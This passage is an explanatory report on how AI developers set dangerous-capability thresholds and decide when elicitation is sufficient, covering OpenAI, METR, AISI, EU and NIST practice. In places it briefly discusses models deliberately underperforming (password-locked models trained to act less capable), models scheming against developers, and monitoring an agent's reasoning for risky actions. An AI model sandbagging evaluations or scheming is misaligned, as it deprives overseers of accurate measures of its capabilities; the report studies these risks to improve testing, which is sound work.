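With 60 passes in 200 independent attempts, the interval would shrink to about 24% to 37%. Running the same 20 tasks ten times also gives 200 attempts, but they are less informative, because if those tasks happen to be unusually hard for the model, they are hard in every run. METR also argued that moving from 95% to 99% confidence usually adds little, since most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place. A developer with a limited budget would often do better to spend it on new tasks or a better threat model than on more runs.

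Developers also set early-warning scores below the real threshold so they have time to prepare. In the invented example with the four-hour limit for release, suppose scores double every four months and the developer tests every four months. A model that scores just over two hours today could reach the limit by the next test, so the warning should come at two hours.

OpenAI similarly sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. A score above an indicative threshold suggests that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the evidence and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it has reached neither the High nor the Critical capability threshold. Since a low score can end the inquiry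 and a high one often leads to further study, there is good reason to set the indicative thresholds low.

### The thresholds developers use

OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk. The table summarizes OpenAI's definitions.

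| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses connected equipment to make a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Produces zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal, in both cases without human guidance |
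| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model rated High needs strong security during development. For biology and cybersecurity, it also needs misuse safeguards before release. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

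Anthropic divides chemical and biological risks in a similar way. Its CB-1 threshold covers helping people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers helping more capable groups produce novel and far more destructive ones. For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a sustained twofold speed-up in progress, which would come much earlier than the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI's Critical level requires.

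A developer can apply either speed-up test only after the speed-up has happened. If OpenAI needed six months of data to confirm that progress was five times as fast, it would have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate by then. OpenAI therefore calls its fivefold measure a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it would help actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is closer to what the public cares about than a test score is, but it makes the threshold harder to apply because evaluators have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and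 how much damage they would do. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

### Treating a threshold as reached

Evaluators often can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on. OpenAI has dealt with this by treating a threshold as reached when it can't rule that out. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

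GPT-6 Astra was the first case at the Critical level. In early August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule that level out, based on only a few days of test results and some expert assessments. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the weights, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent. These stricter controls had been in place for more than three weeks when OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1.

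The argument for this rule is that the two errors do unequal harm. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would do 1 unit of harm and leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50. If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, safeguards are worth having when 50 × p is greater than 1 × (1 − p), which is true for any p above about 2%. A developer that waited until it thought the model was probably dangerous would therefore add safeguards far too late.

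But "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. Evaluators can rarely rule anything out completely, so someone decides which doubts are serious enough, and the public doesn't learn whether that person had 5% or 60% in mind. The rule can also tempt developers to skip difficult tests, because a developer that already has the required safeguards loses little by accepting the higher rating. It would help if developers published a rough probability with each precautionary rating and said what evidence would change it.

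The rule is also more burdensome at higher levels. For Critical models, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI paused only part of the work.

### Numbers or descriptions

METR wanted its protocol to give a number that developers could commit to in advance, and to leave as little as possible to the subjective judgment of a small group. Outsiders can check a number, and it also shows how close a model is to the threshold and how fast successive models are approaching it. A verdict of "not High" shows neither, so the next model could be High without warning.

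The argument against numerical thresholds is that they may rely on a precise measurement of the wrong thing. METR itself said that the time a task takes a person isn't a great measure of how hard it is for a model, or of how dangerous the ability is. Its protocol wouldn't catch a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using computers. OpenAI therefore states its thresholds in words and has its Safety Advisory Group reach a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

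That lets experts discount a contaminated test, but a company under pressure could also use it to discount a test with an inconvenient result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about the 2025 thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity, and notes that the framework includes almost nothing about the tests.

In November 2026 OpenAI moved partway towards numerical thresholds. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards that would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to define the limits using perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing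 among four equally likely options.

Perplexity changes smoothly, and developers can measure it without building any dangerous tasks. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity is even less directly related to the feared harm than METR's hours, since predicting text well is at best weak, indirect evidence that a model could break into a power company.

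Numerical thresholds seem best for deciding when a developer must stop and look more closely, and descriptive thresholds for deciding what it has found. A developer could make its descriptions stricter by specifying in advance what would meet them, such as how many systems count as "many".

### Fixed or revisable

METR warned that developers who revise their tests after a model crosses a threshold might face intense pressure to build ones that give the result they want. Yet it expected its own thresholds to need revision. It suggested setting the first ones very low, and thought that when a model crossed one, developers should often pause and build better tests instead of taking expensive precautions against a danger that might not exist.

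These positions are compatible if the developer actually pauses while it improves its tests. It then loses time whatever the results, so it gains less from a convenient revision. If it carries on in the meantime, it is treating the threshold as optional.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, arguing that the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many needed society-wide solutions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, because the first version had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The developer of such a model would still have to decide whether to release it, even though society may well need to respond too. The same revision made AI self-improvement a separate category. This was an improvement because the ability to speed up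 AI research calls for different tests from the ability to survive and spread without human help.

OpenAI also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026, after concluding that Astra might be Critical, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. When it rated Astra in September, it applied essentially the 2025 definition. This was better than changing the definition after the model was finished, but OpenAI then had to work out what safeguards a Critical model needs when it already had one.

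One remedy is to take the decision away from developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation under which a qualified agency, such as the American government's testing center, would set capability thresholds. Regulators could block models that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he suggests no values for the thresholds. OpenAI wants its proposed limits to change as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people's own abilities develop.

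An agency would have less reason than a developer to raise a threshold just before a launch, though it would depend on developers for much of its evidence. Until such an agency exists, a reasonable rule would let developers lower a threshold whenever they learn of a new danger but require independent experts to approve any increase. METR recommended that independent experts examine new evaluations and their results, with public scrutiny where possible. A developer that raises a threshold should publish how its current models rate under the old one, so that readers can see whether any model passes only because of the change.

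## Written rules for when elicitation is enough

A threshold is informative only if the model had a fair chance of reaching it. Testers can almost always try another prompt, tool or round of training, so they need a way to decide when to stop. The guidelines METR published in 2024 are more specific about when to stop than the European and American guidance that followed.

METR wanted a score that allows for a plausible amount of later improvement without testers having to make all of it themselves. It also worried that a developer could cheat by tweaking a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do if testers actively try to improve the model's results.

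### METR's procedure

Testers work with two sets of tasks. They experiment on the development set and keep the test set for the final score.

Evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. They also give it the best scaffolding available, which must at least let it reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks that produce more text than it can take in at once. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffolding, they use whichever performs best. A new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at something basic, such as using a tool's required format, isn't ready for testing.

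Testers then look at why the model still fails and sort the failures into three types.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on almost any task | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and run the task again, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
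| Tradeoff | A fix is easy for this task but may cause trouble on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it uses up its budget | Treat it as spurious, or leave it as a failure after trying to fix it on the development set |

The tradeoff category exists because some fixes can make the model worse at other tasks. Telling the model to check its work less would let the run in the example succeed, but the model might then miss errors elsewhere.

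Failures caused by bugs are always spurious, but those caused by a model's bad habits are harder to classify. METR suggests that a bad habit is spurious if it consistently errs in the same direction and an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it. If a model always assumes tasks are easier than they are, a little training could probably fix that. If it underestimates the difficulty of some tasks and overestimates it for others, it has poor judgment, which is a real failure.

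On the development set, testers repeatedly find the most important causes of failure and try to fix them. They can stop once they have fixed or patched every spurious failure and have addressed all the major types of failure, or just the top five if new types are emerging. A real failure counts as addressed once testers have made a good-faith attempt to fix it, even if the model still can't do the task.

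The second condition keeps the work from going on forever, but the number five is arbitrary, and so is how broadly a team defines a "type". A team that counts "uses the browser badly" as one type has four more to address, but if it splits that problem into five narrow types, it could finish after addressing only the browser. An outside reviewer should check how the team grouped its failures as well as how many it addressed.

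Testers also look for red flags. If repeated runs of a task marked out of 10 score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8, the instructions may be ambiguous or a lucky guess may earn a high mark. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If the model does much better on the development set than on the test set, the testers may have tailored their fixes to the development tasks. If the score falls significantly after they exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

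At the end, testers read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain the shortfall. A third party can then check the transcripts to see whether the rules allow testers to leave each failure unfixed. The testers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. They don't have to rule out every improvement, and METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces large gains within a week.

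This declaration is useful, but it depends on what the testers know, so an inexperienced team could make it honestly and be badly wrong. METR therefore suggests checking declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the score, or by comparing projected performance with what the model later achieves. Without such a check, a developer has little evidence that its declarations are reliable.

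METR had not carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are natural groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Like any written rules, the guidelines let an outsider check that a team took certain steps, but following them doesn't show how close the score is to what the model can do. METR suggested, but did not firmly require, checking this by applying the whole procedure to a password-locked model, which is trained to act less capable unless it receives a password. If the procedure works, the final score should be the same with or without the lock.

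### How the labels change the score

In an invented example, a model makes 40 attempts at a set of test tasks. It succeeds in 12, fails spuriously in 10, fails because of tradeoffs in 6 and has real failures in the other 12. The developer's threshold is 50%.

| Runs counted as successes | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual successes only | 12 | 30% |
| Actual successes and spurious failures | 22 | 55% |
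| Actual successes, spurious failures and tradeoffs | 28 | 70% |

METR allows testers to use either of the last two counts, and both put the model over the threshold. But the 55% score depends heavily on the labels. If a reviewer decides that three of the ten failures labeled spurious were real, the score drops to 47.5% and the model is under the threshold.

Such disagreements are likely because the categories are similar. In METR's lists, giving up with plenty of budget left is a spurious failure, abandoning a particular approach too easily is a tradeoff, and misjudging how much budget different approaches will need is a real failure. A model that tries one approach, decides the alternatives would take too long and stops halfway through its budget could fit all three descriptions. A developer that wanted a low score could reasonably argue that the failure was real.

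Counting spurious failures as successes can also make a model look too capable, because a model that refuses a task might have failed it anyway. In the example, the model succeeded in half of the 24 runs that had no spurious or tradeoff failure. If testers fixed and reran the ten spurious failures and the model succeeded in half of them, it would have 17 successes and a score of 42.5%. Doing the same for the tradeoffs, with the same success rate, would add three more successes and bring the score to exactly 50%. The true success rate on the reruns could be higher or lower than half. It could be lower, for example, if the model most often refuses the most harmful tasks and those are also the hardest.

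Testers should therefore repeat the runs whenever they can. It would also help if the person labeling the failures didn't know the threshold, and if developers published the score under each way of counting. With results as close as these, readers would learn more from those scores than from a single figure.

The choice matters even after allowing for luck. If the 40 runs are independent, the 95% interval is about 17% to 47% for the raw score of 30%, which is entirely below the threshold, and about 27% to 59% for the repeated-run score of 42.5%. METR's example protocol treats a model as over the threshold unless the whole interval is below it, so this model would count as under the threshold with the raw score and over it with the repeated-run score.

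Successes can be spurious too, such as when a grading bug gives full marks to a wrong answer. METR makes these harder to discount than spurious failures, because a developer could otherwise explain away inconvenient successes. Testers should alter and rerun a task only if it has a clear bug or if people who repeat it find it significantly easier than it was originally. If the model seems to have memorized a solution, they should exclude the task only if they have specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations, and not just because the score is surprisingly high. These rules make sense when the main worry is a developer that wants its model to look harmless, but they allow some overestimation of the model's capabilities.

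Sorting failures properly also takes a lot of reading. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review that found refusals and faults in tool use among 6,390 transcripts from the institute's tests. Many of AISI's transcripts are dozens of pages long. At 15 minutes each, reading all 6,390 would take one person about 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work.

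### Rules for running elicitation experiments

AISI summarizes its own rules in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They are mainly meant to make experiments trustworthy and comparable. Researchers measure the model's baseline performance before they change anything, decide what kind of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot. They report results in a common format and include changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

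The protocol's checklist also covers writing prompts and building scaffolds. Researchers are supposed to detect and fix egregious failures, make sure that the model uses its tools appropriately, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms and has a working group on them. Exhausting the techniques is a demanding standard, and the summary doesn't include a way to tell when a researcher has met it. METR's top-five rule is more practical in that respect, even though the number is arbitrary.

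The record should include failed attempts. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%. If the results are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 42% on average. Someone who reports only that prompt will appear to have found a large improvement, but its score will tend to fall back to 30% on new tasks. Readers who know about the other 19 attempts can see that luck might explain the result.

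A separate test set deals with the same problem more directly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives guidance on behalf of ten members, including the EU, Britain and the United States. It recommends dividing test questions into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves and 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings. They use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score and shouldn't look at them while tuning. The guidance describes tuning on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

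This division makes the final score less precise. If evaluators have 100 questions and keep 25 for the final test, a model that answers 15 of the 25 correctly scores 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 79%. The percentages for the division are only a rule of thumb, and evaluators with many questions can tune on a smaller share.

This strict separation is in some tension with METR's procedure, which lets testers fix spurious failures during the final test. METR could argue that these fixes work on almost any task, so they can't be tailored to the test set. That is true of fixing a bug that cuts off the instructions, but less clearly true of adding a hint that the tester thinks would help with any task. Testers should therefore write down such hints before they open the test set and add only bug fixes afterwards.

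The network wrote its guidance for automatically graded tests and mostly left out tests of agents, although it says many of the practices apply to agents too. It also warns that the company running a model can accidentally degrade it, for example by compressing its weights to save money. Evaluators can catch this by comparing early results with the developer's published scores. Without this check, they could spend weeks improving prompts for a degraded model.

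### What official rules ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimize under-elicitation and deception by the model. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Their elicitation must also match how they expect customers to use the model, with similar scaffolding and tools.

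The code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so the standard rises as techniques improve. It is more specific about resources. Evaluation teams need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower scores. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This helps prevent rushed testing but doesn't ensure good elicitation.

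Developers don't have to follow the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission could enforce against them from August 2, 2026.

Outsiders can compare the requirement only with what developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) did this for eight developers, looking for measures such as extra computation, better scaffolding and fine-tuning. But a developer could report every measure and still have done each one badly. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, from the blog AI Lab Watch, suggests a better check for developers that want to keep their scaffolding secret. They could run the same model with the strongest relevant public scaffolding, or test their own scaffolding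 on a well-known benchmark, and publish the comparison. If the secret scaffolding did worse than the public one, the dangerous-capability scores would probably be too low.

In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of suggested practices, recommends that developers maximize a model's performance through prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means. If an attacker could still apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, it recommends that developers account for the gap when they interpret the results.

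Suppose evaluators have two weeks and $5,000, while the attacker in their threat model has three months and $100,000. Under the EU code, they should find a way to match what the attacker could get out of the model. Under the NIST draft, they could finish the test and allow for the difference. NIST doesn't say how large the allowance should be, so a developer could make it very small. For tests of safeguards, NIST suggests making the testers' job easier by giving them extra access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts. Evaluators could do the same in capability tests when they can't match an attacker's time or money.

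Neither document tells testers how to know when they have done enough elicitation. That may be unavoidable while the methods are changing quickly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on another draft until March 2026, says consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge.

### Three views of sufficient effort

One view is that testers should look for the model's ceiling, the best performance that anyone could get from it, mainly because users will collectively try far more approaches than testers can. Suppose each new approach has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a large improvement. A team that tries 20 approaches has about a 2% chance of finding one. If 500 users each try 20 different approaches, at least one user will almost certainly succeed and can tell the others. Users often repeat one another's ideas, so the real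 difference is smaller, but they also have months or years to keep trying. A reader made a related point in a comment on *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, which listed training on tasks similar to the test as a bonus. The reader thought such training was a key part of adequate safety testing.

Nobody can tell when they have reached a ceiling, so a developer that took this standard literally would never finish, while a looser reading would let it stop at any point and claim success. Heavy fine-tuning also makes it unclear whether testers have revealed an ability or taught it. If a model can design an attack only after training on thousands of expert solutions, the result is alarming for a threat model about a government with such experts, but it is little evidence of what a lone novice could do with the model.

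Others would match the elicitation effort to what the relevant actor could supply. The EU code sets this as the minimum. AISI uses elicitation experiments to study how much different attackers could get from a model, and distinguishes them by their skill at elicitation, their computing budget, and their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. The advantage of this approach is that the score measures what the actor in the threat model could do with the model. A test for the data analyst with $1,000, for example, shouldn't depend on a technique that costs $50,000.

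But an attacker's abilities can grow quickly with no effort of their own. Once an expert publishes a good scaffold, the data analyst can download it for free. Testers should therefore match what the actor could plausibly obtain during the whole period the decision covers, including tools that other people build. For a model that causes harm on its own, there is no attacker to match, so the better comparison is with the tools, permissions and computation that legitimate users will give it. The EU code's second minimum covers this.

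Eliciting modestly and adding a safety margin takes less work. This makes sense when a model is far from dangerous, because a full test would require a lot of effort and might reveal little. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* notes that developers can also use easier tasks at this stage, provided that a model would pass them before it became dangerous and that the full test is ready by then. Easier tasks can give early warning, though they can't measure how dangerous a model is.

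The same post explains that developers don't know how big a margin to leave, because the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict. On a Meta cyber benchmark, for example, Google used basic techniques to raise performance on one class of tests from 5% to 100%, so even a margin that allowed for a tenfold increase would have been too small. The post concludes that developers basically have to use the core techniques (fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and basic tools) and can rely on a margin only for the gap that remains.

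These approaches can be combined. METR's (2025) example safety framework for developers, for instance, calls for both state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins. A sensible policy would be to use core techniques and a wide margin while scores are far below the threshold, then match the relevant actor's elicitation as scores approach it, keeping some margin for later improvements. Trying to find the model's maximum capability is worth the effort mainly when a mistake would be irreversible, which depends on who can get the model and in what form.

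### Open weights, theft and staged access

Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model scores 25% with good prompts and tools, 40% with a scaffold that takes a skilled team a month to build, and 65% after fine-tuning. A developer that offers the model only through its own website, without fine-tuning, could reasonably argue that the model is below the threshold. A developer that sells fine-tuning or publishes the weights couldn't, because users could reach 65%.

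A developer can't take published weights back, so it also has to consider techniques that don't exist yet. *Safety case template for frontier AI* says that the safety argument for an open model may therefore require more foresight. Another comment on *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives an example from the period when OpenAI's o1 had shown the value of training models to reason at length. If a developer published a model's weights before it could reproduce that training, its tests would miss capabilities that other people could later add. With open weights, the developer has to consider anyone who might want the model in the next several years, which makes the case for trying to find the most the model can do much stronger.

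Outsiders can also fine-tune a closed model if they steal its weights. The EU code asks developers to protect their models against attackers including groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. A group that could steal a model's weights could probably afford to fine-tune it. A developer that isn't confident of keeping such a group out should therefore judge its model by the 65% score, even if it never offers fine-tuning. NIST advises developers not to build a model whose safety relies on secrecy until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

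Theft also becomes a danger earlier than misuse by customers, since a thief can take a model that is still in training. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends testing a model during training in case it is stolen, before internal use in case it schemes against its developer, and before release in case people misuse it. The paper suggests repeating the tests about every three months, because developers and users both get better at elicitation.

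Staged access, in which a developer releases a model to a small group first, allows more modest elicitation at the start. The developer can watch what the group achieves and withdraw the model if users are getting much more out of it than the testers did. NIST encourages developers to consider releases that provide this kind of evidence without significant risk. But withdrawal helps only if the developer notices the problem in time, and a user who has already written an exploit will still have it. Early users chosen for their good behavior may also never attempt what a criminal would. A developer that starts with limited access should therefore test again, with more effort, each time it widens the group or lets users change more of the model.

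## Experiments on how much elicitation raises a score

Any rule about when to stop eliciting depends on an assumption about how much further elicitation would raise the model's score. Researchers can test this assumption by giving the same model the same tasks and changing only the elicitation. These experiments show how much a particular kind of help raised a particular model's score, but not how much it would have risen with help that nobody tried.

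### Early estimates

In 2024, METR tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a simple web service, repairing a server and answering difficult science questions. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. METR meant this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

The base model, which had only learned to predict text, solved 5% of the tasks with a simple scaffold. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30% with much the same scaffold. METR then improved the tools and prompts and had the model propose eight actions at each step, with a second model choosing the best. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. The 95% intervals extended about 6 points either side of the 30% and 38% scores.

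METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once a developer has trained it competently for agent work. The size of both gains is uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which probably makes OpenAI's training look more effective than it was. METR also had no access to the weights, and someone who did might have gained more than 8 points. Two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, which suggests that a team can easily lower a score by accident.

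Percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks, because 8 points may be a small improvement on one and a large one on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with 100 units of computation scores 40%, and a web browser raises its score to 55%. If a similar model without the browser would need 500 units to reach 55%, the gain is 500 / 100 = 5.

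Usually nobody has trained the exact model needed for this comparison, but researchers can often put a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts, math and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so on those benchmarks the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning took only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. For GPT-4, whose training computation cost an estimated $50 million, 0.1% would be $50,000.

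Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, but they relied on results from other people's papers and didn't have high confidence in any one estimate. The gains are also specific to the benchmark. A calculator that gives a gain of 20 on math problems may not help at all with writing an exploit, so a developer shouldn't use these figures as a safety margin for a different kind of task.

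### Changing the scaffold

Some readers suspected that METR's time-horizon results were too low because METR uses general scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models. In February 2026 METR compared the two kinds of scaffold. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million.

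METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results to see whether any difference could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising somewhat near 8 million tokens, so METR ran it again with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

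This is good evidence that a polished commercial scaffold doesn't automatically beat a simple one, but weaker evidence that scaffolds don't matter. Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering more help even though no user was present. METR thought that extra prompting against giving up early might improve the results moderately. Its preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR was already using the better of its two scaffolds for each model.

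*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. Starace, an independent researcher, tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning tasks for AI assistants, with three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the ReAct scaffold and 84% with one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points.

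The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 excludes runs affected by a software fault on Anthropic's side, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a planning scaffold more helpful. The gap could well be smaller in a normal setup.

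One result is harder to explain away because it involves two scaffolds with identical tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro got its best score on the harder questions, 86%, with a scaffold in which the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out. With the same scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% on the easier questions, well below its scores with the other scaffolds. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a scaffold that works well for one model will suit another.

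Sometimes changing a setting raises the same model's score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model kept its earlier reasoning and used compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long conversation to make room. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar effect for a stronger model. Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in a scaffold with these features, at a cost of $19,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the second scaffold even with its reasoning effort set to none.

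OpenAI looked into the settings because it was puzzled by Sol's low score, knowing that the model had done well on harder problems. Puzzle games reveal little about dangerous abilities, but the case is relevant because a developer has less reason to investigate a surprisingly low score on a test of whether its model can help make a weapon.

### Inviting other teams

A public contest can reveal what an evaluator's own team has missed. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two contests that their organization, Palisade Research, helped run. The first had 20 capture-the-flag challenges, a 48-hour limit and $7,500 in prizes. Palisade picked the challenges expecting its existing agent to solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents each solved 19. The developers of one of those four had spent about 500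 hours on their scaffold, while another entrant had spent 17.

The second contest had 62 challenges. The best agent solved 20, and Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its scaffolding for that. If Palisade had been the only tester, it would have reported a success rate of 8% instead of 32%.

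Teams in the contests could choose their own models, so the contests weren't controlled experiments. But Petrov and Volkov also give an example in which the model stayed the same. Earlier researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, a set of cybersecurity challenges. A Palisade team raised that to 92% in five weeks.

Contests will still miss some methods. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though another startup joined uninvited. A developer would also be reluctant to give the public a helpful-only model or its secret test tasks, so contests are probably most useful for finding better scaffolds, which the developer can then test privately.

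### Raising the token budget

Evaluators cap how long an agent can work, partly to save money. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests in which AISI and Irregular used much higher caps than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones. The samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

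AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. It suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. In that example, multiplying the budget by 25 adds 25 percentage points, so if the pattern continued, 1.25 billion tokens would bring the model to 55%. AISI's runs with the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average, so at a similar price per token the larger budget might cost $250 per attempt. An attacker with one valuable target could easily afford that, but an evaluator with 70 tasks and five attempts at each would pay $87,500.

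Low token caps reduce scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents use millions of tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token cap therefore has a large effect on time horizons. For the most capable models, AISI's estimate of the cyber time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is uncertain because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which AISI put at 12 hours in May 2026. Progress also appeared about 60% faster at the larger budget. If horizons doubled every five months under the low cap, they would double roughly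 every three under the high one. A developer that kept the low cap would get too little warning before its models reached a threshold.

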